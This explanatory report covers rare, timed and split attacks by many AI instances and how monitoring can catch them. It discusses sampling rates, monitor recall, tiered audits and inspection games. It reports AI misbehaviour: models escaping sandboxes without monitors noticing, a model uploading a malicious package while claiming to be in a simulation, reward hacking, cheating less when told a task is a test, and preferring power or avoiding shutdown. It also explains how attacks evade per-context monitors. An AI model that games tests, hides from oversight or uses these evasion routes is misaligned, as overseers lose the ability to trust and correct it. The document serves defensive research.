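# Rare, timed and split attacks by many AI instances, and how monitoring can catch them

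## What these attacks are and how AI systems are monitored

Companies that run AI systems monitor them for harmful behaviour, usually with software that scores the record of one conversation or task at a time. This works well for harm contained in a single record but badly for harm spread across many. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A bank in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so some customers split a large sum into smaller deposits that are suspicious only when added together.

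US law forbids the practice under the name of structuring. *Appendix G* of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) guidance for bank examiners includes the legal definition: a person commits the offence by making cash transactions of any size, at one or more banks, on one or more days, in order to avoid the report. The offence therefore depends on the person's purpose. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, the advice is not to assume structuring but to look at the account's history and what else the bank knows about the customer, since a shop with steady cash takings could make the same two deposits. If the deposits went to different banks, neither bank would have a record of the total. In September 2026, the US Treasury was considering a higher threshold and rules that take account of how long a bank has known a customer, according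 to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Put requests to an AI system in place of the deposits and most of this carries over.

### From transcript to intervention

A provider can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once. Each running copy is called an *instance* and works on its own task. An instance has access only to its own *context*, which consists of the instructions, messages, tool results and earlier output in view during that task. The stored record of an instance's context and actions is called a *transcript*, and monitoring relies on these transcripts.

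Monitoring usually has four steps. First, the provider records the transcript. Next, a monitor that takes little compute scores how suspicious the transcript looks. If the score is high enough, the transcript gets an *audit*, a closer examination by a strong model or a person that takes more resources. If the audit confirms the suspicion, someone halts the instance, closes the account or withdraws access to a tool.

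*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of running a small computation before a large one to 2001 work on detecting objects in images. In that work, a first layer that used little compute discarded the great majority of negative cases and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. The paper also cites a more recent result that paired a very low-compute first monitor with a language model. The pair kept most of the language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the first monitor alone.

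Two numbers describe how good a monitor is. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases it flags among those it examines, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. The two have to be read together, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the recall of monitors set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless transcripts. At that setting, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations (the numbers a model computes to produce each word) caught 93.1% of the harmful test passages, against 72.7% for a second language model that checked the text.

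Even with those good figures, most of a provider's flags would be false alarms when harmful transcripts are rare. Suppose a million harmless transcripts and ten harmful ones come in in a day. A monitor with 93% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about nine of the harmful transcripts and 50,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in five thousand would be correct. Everyday traffic would probably set off fewer false alarms, because the harmless transcripts Alfano and colleagues used for calibration were deliberately difficult. But even a rate fifty times lower would mean a thousand false alarms a day, which is why the later steps exist and why the people who carry them out are always short of time.

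Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a working pipeline of this kind in its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. It covers the company's own internal use of AI, and two monitors do the first scoring, both running on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of them scores only what the instance wrote, including its reasoning. For most internal users it covers all such output from the most common agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) and 5% of other output that involves reasoning and signs of tool use. The other monitor also takes in the prompts. It covers

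- 25% of the exchanges in which an instance from a common scaffold takes an action,
- 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use,
- 0.02% of all traffic on top of that, and
- everything that the output-only monitor has flagged.

Each of these percentages is a *sampling rate*, the share of tasks or exchanges that the defender examines at all. Within Anthropic alone, the rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on where an agent runs. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

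The output-only monitor flags about 1.2% of the internal traffic it covers. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. That small number is the closest published figure to an *audit budget*, the number of audits a defender can carry out in a given period.

OpenAI disclosed figures for a similar system in March 2026. The company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months, according to the trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. This is somewhat reassuring, but each alert covers a single conversation, so the lack of highest-level alerts is evidence only about harm that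 is visible within one conversation.

Both companies' systems mostly check an instance's actions after it has taken them. The classifier that Alfano and colleagues built produces a score with every word the model processes, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of a reply. This difference affects the *response delay*, the time from a harmful action to when the defender stops further ones. A pipeline that ends with a person reading transcripts will have a longer delay than one that cuts off a reply halfway through.

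### Rare, timed and split

Monitors like these are *per-context monitors*, which score one transcript at a time without using information from the others. An attack can get past them by being hard to find, being too quick, or looking harmless even when someone finds it.

A *rare attack* is harmful action in a very small share of tasks, with normal behaviour in the rest. For example, a coding assistant might do sound work in 9,999 tasks and, in one, leave out the check that keeps strangers out of a customer database. A competent reviewer who read that transcript might well notice the omission, but most likely no reviewer will read it. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a given task has a one in 500 chance of being examined, and a better monitor doesn't change that. Rare attacks can still do serious harm. Anthropic points out that for some dangers, such as an AI undermining important research, most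 of the damage may come from a few opportunities where a single action can have a large effect.

In a *timed attack*, many instances take harmful actions at about the same moment. For example, a thousand instances might each manage a different firm's file archive, and all delete their archives at noon. Any monitor would flag the deletion, and if one instance had done it a day early, the provider would have suspended the other 999 by that evening. Ordinary incident response relies on that gap between the first case and the rest. A timed attack removes the gap, so the first alarm arrives together with all the damage. If the response delay is an hour, whatever happens within that hour goes through, and raising the monitor's recall from 60% to 100% would hardly help.

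A *split attack* divides a harmful task into steps or contexts that each look harmless, like the bank deposits. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a company's assistant hundreds of innocent questions and pieces together from the answers who reports to whom and how the internal systems connect. An employee might ask any one of these questions, and the harm comes only from combining the answers, so the provider could promptly check each transcript with an excellent monitor and find nothing wrong.

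Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder an attack is to catch when its steps are split across contexts, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They treated a set of difficult security exercises as forbidden tasks and had AI agents attempt them in several ways, while keeping the monitor and its instructions the same. When an agent worked step by step within one context, the monitor caught it practically every time at modest false-positive rates. When the steps were in separate contexts under separate user accounts, it caught about 20%. The monitor was a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. A stronger one might do better on the separate pieces, but it still could not use information missing from its input. The results also show that dividing a task into steps is not enough to defeat a per-context monitor if all the steps end up in one transcript.

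An attack can take more than one of these forms. The pieces of a split attack can be scattered through a large volume of ordinary traffic, so the defender has to find them before it can recognise them as parts of an attack. A timed attack is often also rare when measured over a year. Each of the thousand archive instances, for example, did honest work every day but one. Splitting a rare attack has a drawback for the attacker, because each additional piece is another transcript that a random sample may include. The defender is therefore more likely to examine some part of the task, though each part reveals less.

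Papers use different terms for these attacks. This report uses *diffuse attack* for any attack that is rare, timed or split, but Anthropic uses "diffuse" for a kind of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. Other writers on AI safety use it for harm that builds up from many small acts, so in their usage a rare attack with one decisive action is the opposite of diffuse. Brown and colleagues call split attacks "distributed agent attacks", and Azarafrooz calls them "cross-session" threats. Readers should check what each paper means by its terms before comparing numbers.

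### Two kinds of attacker

So far the word "attacker" has covered two very different things.

One is a person who misuses an AI service through many accounts. This person needs a supply of new accounts, which Brown and colleagues assume are freely available, and a plan for dividing the task among them and combining the results. The plan stays with the person, or with a program the person runs, where the provider can't see it. Each instance receives a small, reasonable-looking job and does it without being told the plan. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is of limited help when nothing in the request is harmful. The people behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 worked this way.

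The other is a set of AI instances that act together on their own, with no person directing the harm. They need no accounts, since the company has already deployed them, but they do need a shared aim and some way to coordinate, neither of which is guaranteed. Anthropic distinguishes a model that is *coherently* misaligned, with the same bad aim across a wide range of situations, from one that misbehaves only in particular contexts. A coherently misaligned model might take a small step in one context that makes a larger one possible in another. This is much harder when misbehaviour depends on context, because either the misbehaving instance must gain considerable control over later instances' input, or the same trigger must appear reliably in many similar contexts.

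An instance normally starts each task with a fresh context, so a plan that runs over several tasks has to be stored somewhere else. Azarafrooz lists places where information can build up between sessions, such as an agent's long-term memory store, a shared file, a database entry or a queue of scheduled jobs. This helps defenders somewhat, because such places can have logs. But if the same trigger in many contexts is enough to coordinate them, instances of one model could act alike without exchanging messages, and a clean communication log would then be weak evidence against an attack.

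Anthropic also argues that coherent misalignment, which it considers the most severe kind, may be easier to discover before release, because testers have more chances to see misbehavior that occurs in many situations. A model that misbehaves only in a narrow set of situations may pass every test, so the company relies more on monitoring real use to catch it. In one experiment consistent with this, its researchers deliberately trained a model to put flaws into code only after several contexts had used the same external memory file. The pre-release tests missed this model, but transcript monitoring caught it. The experiment involved a single model with a planted fault, and the researchers had not trained it to hide what it was doing, so a capable model with something to conceal could be harder to catch. Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview itself had no significant coherent misaligned goals.

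Most of the available measurements concern human attackers. Brown and colleagues measured the 20% for split attacks in tests where an outside planner, itself a program, hands out the pieces. How far that result applies to instances acting on their own, as OpenAI's agents did in a break-in in July 2026, is partly a guess. Monitors might detect either kind of attack from similarity between the pieces of a task, but clues about who opened or paid for an account are useful only against people. A company that monitors its own agents can in principle keep every transcript in one place, whereas a single bank can't collect all the records of a customer who uses several banks.

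## Rare attacks and what a sampling rate can catch

Even a company that stores every transcript usually examines only some of them. Its chance of noticing a rare attack depends on the sampling rate, the reviewer's recall, and how often the attacker tries. A short formula combines the three and shows fairly exactly when sampling is a good defence and when it is close to useless.

### The chance of at least one catch

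Call the sampling rate q, the recall r and the number of harmful tasks k. To catch one particular harmful task, the defender has to draw it into the sample, which happens with probability q, and the monitor then has to flag it, which happens with probability r. The probability of both is qr, so the task goes unnoticed with probability 1 − qr. If what happens to one task has no bearing on the others, all k go unnoticed with probability (1 − qr)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

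1 − (1 − qr)^k

The r in this formula has to account for every step of the examination. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful tasks and the person who audits its flags recognises 89% of those, r is about 80%.

If the defender examines 1% of tasks with a recall of 80%, the chance of catching any given attack, qr, is 0.8%. The chance of catching at least one is 55% with 100 attacks and 98% with 500. On average the first catch comes at the 125th attack (1/0.008), but this varies widely. Half the time it comes by the 87th attack, and one time in twenty it takes more than 370 attacks.

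The table gives the chance of at least one catch at other sampling rates, with recall still at 80%. Anthropic uses the lowest rate, 0.2%, for part of its internal traffic.

| Share of tasks examined | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 500 attacks | Average number of attacks up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 1.6% | 15% | 55% | 625 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% | 98% | 125 |
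| 10% | 8% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.25 |

Only the product of q and r matters, so doubling either has the same effect. But recall can't go above 100%, so a monitor with 80% recall can improve by at most a quarter. With 1% sampling, a perfect monitor would raise the chance of catching a single attack from 0.8% to 1%. Keeping the 80% monitor and sampling 10% of tasks would raise it to 8%.

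Sampling works well against many small harms. Suppose a coding assistant handles a million tasks a day and leaves a minor security flaw in one out of every 10,000, or 100 tasks a day. A defender who examines 1% of tasks will on average find the first flaw early on the second day, when the assistant has left about 125. The company can then look for the cause and recheck earlier work. The damage is unpleasant but probably repairable.

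Now suppose the same assistant does only one harmful thing in its whole period of use, which is to hand over the company's most valuable files. The defender misses it 99.2% of the time. In the other 0.8% of cases, the company only learns of its loss, because the catch comes after the fact. If the assistant attacked repeatedly, the first catch would protect against all the later attacks, but here there are none to prevent.

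The formula also depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that the attacks come one after another, with time to respond in between, and that the attacker can't choose tasks with a lower sampling rate.

### What a clean record is worth

Most audits find nothing, so defenders more often have to decide how much to conclude from a clean record. Suppose a share p of all tasks is harmful, and the defender audits n tasks at random with perfect recall. The chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the defender would have found something more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate after n audits without a finding. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

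After 30,000 clean audits, the upper bound on the rate of harmful tasks is one in 10,000, or 100 per million. At 80% recall, each audit counts as 0.8 of an audit, and the bound rises to 125 per million. The true rate may be zero, but a provider with a million tasks a day could also have 100 harmful ones every day and, by chance, still get 30,000 clean audits. Lowering the bound to one per million would take three million clean audits with perfect recall, or 3.75 million at 80%.

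People can't do that many audits. Researchers at Anthropic read 50 transcripts a week for its internal monitoring, and at that rate 30,000 audits would take more than eleven years. Monitors have also flagged those transcripts, so they aren't a random sample and the rule doesn't apply to them. Any bound low enough to be interesting therefore depends on audits by AI models and on their actual recall.

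In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) calculated a bound of this kind for ChatGPT. They found that a new type of misbehaviour would have to occur in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or about 29 per million, for an automated audit of about 700,000 conversations to find it reliably. The simple rule would have given about 4 per million. Their threshold was higher because they did not expect the audit to recognise a new type from a single example, so they required ten. They also allowed for up to ten new types while keeping the overall risk of a miss at 5%. At their threshold, the sample would contain 20 cases on average.

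The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. That result depends on the assumption that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times, and the evidence for this is thin. It comes from one earlier behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method would have found this behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released, but the behaviour was fairly common.

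A bound also covers only the tasks the defender could have sampled. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, traffic from OpenAI's API, the coding tool Codex and all conversations with file attachments. Since q was zero for this traffic, the clean record provides no evidence about it.

Anthropic discovered such a gap in 2026. It was looking for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents. In August it discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Improving the monitor would not have helped, because it never received those transcripts.

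The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them. The search found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else of similar severity. If each run left one transcript, a random sample of 9.2 million would have had only about a 13% chance of including any of them. A defender who knows what sign an attack leaves can do far better than random sampling while reading the same number of transcripts, but the first stage will miss an attack that leaves some other sign.

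### When a monitor keeps missing the same thing

The formula treats each harmful task as an independent trial. This is reasonable for random sampling, since the defender controls the randomness, but much more doubtful for recall.

Two monitors with the same 80% recall can differ greatly in how well they catch repeated attacks. Suppose one monitor has an 80% chance of catching each attack, independently and whatever its kind. Another always catches four of five equally common kinds of attack and never catches the fifth. Both would have 80% recall on a test with an even mixture of the five kinds. If the defender examines everything and the attacker tries ten times, the first monitor has about a one in ten million chance of missing every attempt. The second is certain to miss them all if they are all of the fifth kind.

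Sampling doesn't remove the difference. At a sampling rate of 1%, the formula gives a 98% chance of catching at least one of 500 attacks. If the attacker picks one of the five kinds at random and keeps to it, the second monitor's chance is just under 80%, and further attacks can't raise it above 80%. In general, using average recall in the formula overestimates the chance of detection whenever recall differs between kinds of attack and the attacker repeats one kind. If the monitor misses the first attack it examines, that attack was probably of a kind it handles badly, so it is likely to miss the next one as well.

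The same problem weakens the correction for recall in the 3/n bound. Raising the bound from 100 to 125 harmful tasks per million is right only if the monitor would catch 80% of the harmful tasks actually present. If they are all of the fifth kind, which the monitor misses, clean audits put no upper bound on their number, whether there are 30,000 audits or 30 million.

Real monitors probably lie somewhere between these extremes, but some evidence suggests that their misses cluster. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the transcripts of the break-ins, the ones that read the model's reasoning after the fact caught every incident except the worst, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Throughout that run, the model had written that it was working in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim and judged that the actions did no real harm.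 Ten more runs with the same reasoning would very likely have passed too. Such repetition is plausible for copies of one model, since four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in another incident.

In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a monitor's recall also differed from one kind of escape attempt to another. Researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a model can reach, while the monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually carried out, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The count excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the developer's safeguards were off.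 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The figures also suggest that a recall measured on last year's model may be too high for this year's.

A defender who can examine everything, setting q to 1, no longer misses attacks through sampling, but still misses those the monitor fails to recognise. In the running example, the chance of catching a single decisive act rises from 0.8% to 80%, provided the monitor can recognise that kind of act. More examination by the same monitor then adds nothing. The defender does better to plant test attacks of many kinds, measure recall for each kind separately and work on the kinds with the lowest recall. A second monitor helps to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses.

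### Estimating rare failures before release

Ideally, developers would know how often a model misbehaves before anyone uses it. But tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day, so a failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen daily. If a model fails on average once per million queries, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million queries.

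Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge the gap by extrapolation. Their method starts from the randomness in a model's replies. A query that the model has refused a hundred times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. The probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour is its *elicitation probability*. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query with a probability of 0.1% is a hundred times as likely to produce the behaviour as one with 0.001%, even if both passed the test.

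The researchers estimate this probability p for every query in the test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and storms, implies that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

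For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −6.9, so going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. If this pattern holds, the logarithm will be −5.2 at one in 10,000 and −3.9 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 2%, 20 times that of the worst query in the test.

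Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so the misses must have been large. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores of all queries followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the errors that lead a company to release an unsafe model.

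They also forecast the chance that n queries, each asked once, produce at least one harmful reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the sampling formula with the elicitation probabilities in place of qr. Many small chances add up, so the overall risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to succeed. Forecasts of this risk based on 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of 20 on average.

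The study is less useful for harm that comes from the model rather than the user. The researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 instructions for an AI assistant, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of them led Claude to prefer options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had made the bad option more likely than the good one, which is when a developer needs a forecast. In those cases, the simpler method had an error of 0.18. The researchers note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

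The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as queries in the test, and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's replies. Both assumptions fail for a determined attacker. The largest deployment in the study was also at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the line over a factor of a million. A rare attack by an AI instance might also involve narrow misbehaviour that occurs only in response to a trigger. If the trigger doesn't occur in the test, the ten highest scores come from unrelated queries, and a line through them can't predict what happens when the trigger does occur.

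Newer work has mostly tried to measure small probabilities with fewer replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first showed that testing one reply per request can miss harmful answers. The study put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but after 10,000 replies to each request, 74% had drawn at least one harmful answer. These counts depend on an automatic judge, and with so many replies even rare errors can inflate them. If the judge wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, that alone would give about 63% of the requests at least one "harmful" answer.

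To avoid such large numbers of replies, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, collect replies from the altered version, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of them is 5,000 times less likely in the original, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including such an answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than sampling the original model directly for the same accuracy. It requires access to the model's internals, and the result holds only for one exact wording of a request, because harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

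*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also samples in the space of a model's activations, but it estimates the probability of individual rare events directly and does not forecast when failures will appear at scale. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study models that outsiders can reach only through their replies. They steer the search step by step towards more severe behaviour. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated the probability of extreme resource consumption on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the prompts come from an artificial distribution, the estimates are suitable for comparing models but don't show how often real users will meet the behaviour.

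### Tests that models recognise

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. 凤凰网 reports that AISI has found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

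Tests are usually easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests often had a recognisable format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution".

The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is patchier. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational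 Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the same fivefold drop applied to a rare and serious behaviour, which nobody has shown, a bound of 100 per million from tests would correspond to almost 500 per million in use.

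One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations users had with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness in these replayed conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The share of bad replies serves directly as a forecast of the share in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes the method among the company's measures.

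Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast was too low mainly because the replay environment differed from the real one. Overall, replay was about as accurate as assuming that the new model would misbehave at the old model's rate. It was more accurate mainly where rates had changed by half or more, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release.

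Replay can miss very rare failures, as any other sample can. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble is likely and correcting the estimate afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues do for single requests. This method would still miss a failure that depends on an ability the earlier model lacked, if none of the old conversations gives the new model a chance to use that ability.

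## Dividing a limited audit budget

A company that monitors every transcript has to deal with false alarms. Suppose it has ten million transcripts, ten of them harmful, and a monitor with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 8 harmful transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,250 is correct. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per transcript would spend most of a working year on the flagged transcripts.

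If a share p of transcripts is harmful, and the monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is one in a million, so better recall hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. A monitor with perfect recall would add two correct flags to the 10,008. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.25 million. Confirming a rate that low would take a test on 3.75 million harmless transcripts with no false positives.

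### What tiers save and what they lose

Reviewing transcripts in tiers reduces the load. Suppose this monitor is the cheap first tier, a strong model reviews the transcripts it flags, and a person reads those the model also flags. The strong model flags 90% of the harmful transcripts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, and the person recognises 95% of the harmful transcripts they read.

| Tier | Transcripts examined | Harmful ones among them | Harmful ones recognised | False alarms passed on |
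|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 10,000,000 | 10 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Strong model | 10,008 | 8 | 7.2 | 100 |
| Person | 107 | 7.2 | 6.8 | |

The person now has about 18 hours of reading, and one transcript in 15 is harmful. If the strong model takes 100 times as much compute per transcript as the cheap monitor, running the strong model on all ten million transcripts would take about 90 times as much compute as using the two together.

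Using tiers lowers recall. Each tier receives only what the previous one passed on, so their recalls multiply. If the cheap monitor has 80% recall, the strong model 90% and the reviewer 95%, overall recall is about 68%, and the three tiers together miss almost a third of the harmful transcripts. Even if the strong model and the reviewer were perfect, overall recall would be only 80%.

It therefore makes sense to lower the first monitor's flagging threshold. Suppose this raises its recall to 95% and its false-positive rate to 1%. Overall recall rises to 81%, and total compute nearly doubles. But the strong model now has to review 100,000 harmless transcripts, and if it still wrongly flags 1% of them, the human reviewer gets 1,000 false alarms instead of 100. The real number would probably be lower, because the additional transcripts looked less suspicious to the first monitor.

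A company has to measure each tier's percentages on the transcripts that reach that tier. A harmless transcript that the cheap monitor flags usually has something odd about it (perhaps a security engineer was testing passwords), so the strong model is more likely to flag it than an average harmless transcript. The strong model may also catch a larger share of the harmful transcripts it receives than of harmful transcripts in general, if both monitors recognise the obvious attacks. A company that tests each tier separately on a general set and multiplies the results can therefore underestimate both the false alarms and the attacks caught.

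Recall also depends on which agent the company is monitoring, as AISI's escape tests suggested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave agents a side task alongside an ordinary one and had another model flag any agent pursuing a second task. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the relative strength of the two models affected the monitor's accuracy.

People also fail to follow up on warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and a security tool had raised an alert as early as June 27. The reviewer's 95% in the example therefore has to account for whether anyone acts on what the reviewer finds, as well as whether the reviewer finds it.

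### Inspection games

In these examples the harmful transcripts turn up at random, but an attacker who knows something about the monitoring will prefer the tasks that get the least of it. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources chooses how likely each inspection is, and the inspected party then chooses where to cheat. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) works out how best to use a fixed number of inspections, for example on seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from an ordinary statistical test and adds an opponent who can manipulate the data to conceal illegal actions.

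A small version of Dresher's game shows why inspections must be unpredictable. An inspector can inspect once, on either Monday or Tuesday. The inspected party wants to cheat once and can see whether the inspector has already come. If the inspector always comes on the same day, the inspected party can cheat on the other day without being caught, so the inspector has to choose the day at random.

The inspector does best to come on Monday with a probability of one third. Suppose the inspected party gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector comes on Monday with probability p, cheating on Monday gains (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average. Waiting gains p on average, because the inspected party can cheat safely on Tuesday if the inspector has already come, and otherwise it expects an inspection and behaves. The two gains are equal when p is one third, and any other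 value gives the inspected party a better option. With even odds, it could wait and gain a half. An early inspection reveals that no more will come, so the inspector should hold the inspection back more often than not. Similarly, a company whose reviewers read 50 transcripts a week shouldn't regularly finish them by Wednesday if an attacker could find out.

Maschler (1966) studied an inspector who announces the odds of inspecting on each day and commits to them, but keeps the actual day secret. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this analysis to several violations of different value. Suppose the inspector loses 1 if cheating goes undetected and still loses 0.5 if it is detected, since the treaty has been broken either way. Without a commitment, the inspector would be tempted to save the inspection whenever good behaviour seemed likely, and the inspected party knows this.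 In equilibrium, the inspected party cheats on Monday two times out of three, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If the inspector commits to inspecting on Monday with a probability just above one third, the inspected party no longer benefits from cheating that day. It waits, and the inspector's average loss falls to about 1/3, all of it from weeks in which the inspection was used on Monday. The inspected party has to believe the announced odds, so von Stengel describes the inspector using a roulette wheel or another device with verifiable odds.

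*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the same approach to organisations such as hospitals, which check whether staff have opened patients' records without good reason. The defender commits to an audit probability for every target, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, picks the most profitable target. Blocki and colleagues justify this assumption with the computer security principle that a safeguard should still work when its design is public. By that standard, a company can publish its sampling rates if the allocation is sound, though it must keep secret which tasks the random draw has picked. If the allocation is flawed, keeping the rates secret helps only until someone works out where the gaps are.

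An announcement deters only someone who has something to lose. If the inspected party has nothing to lose by getting caught, the best probability for Monday rises to a half, and the loss with an announcement rises from a third to a half. A person with plenty of spare accounts has almost nothing to lose. Nobody knows whether the threat of shutdown or retraining would change how an AI instance behaves. It therefore seems safer to place audits according to the damage they prevent and to treat any deterrence as a bonus.

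### Where the audits should go

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks. An attack would do 100 units of damage in each of 1,000 tasks and 10 units in each of the other 9,000. The company can audit 900 tasks. Each audit is perfect and happens before the action takes effect, so it prevents any attack in that task.

If the company spreads its 900 audits evenly, it covers 9% of tasks. An attacker who knows this picks a high-stakes task and succeeds 91% of the time, for an expected loss of 91. If the company instead draws all 900 audits from the high-stakes tasks, it covers 90% of those. An attack on a high-stakes task then has an expected loss of 10, and so does an attack on a low-stakes one, which always succeeds. The worst-case expected loss therefore falls from 91 to 10.

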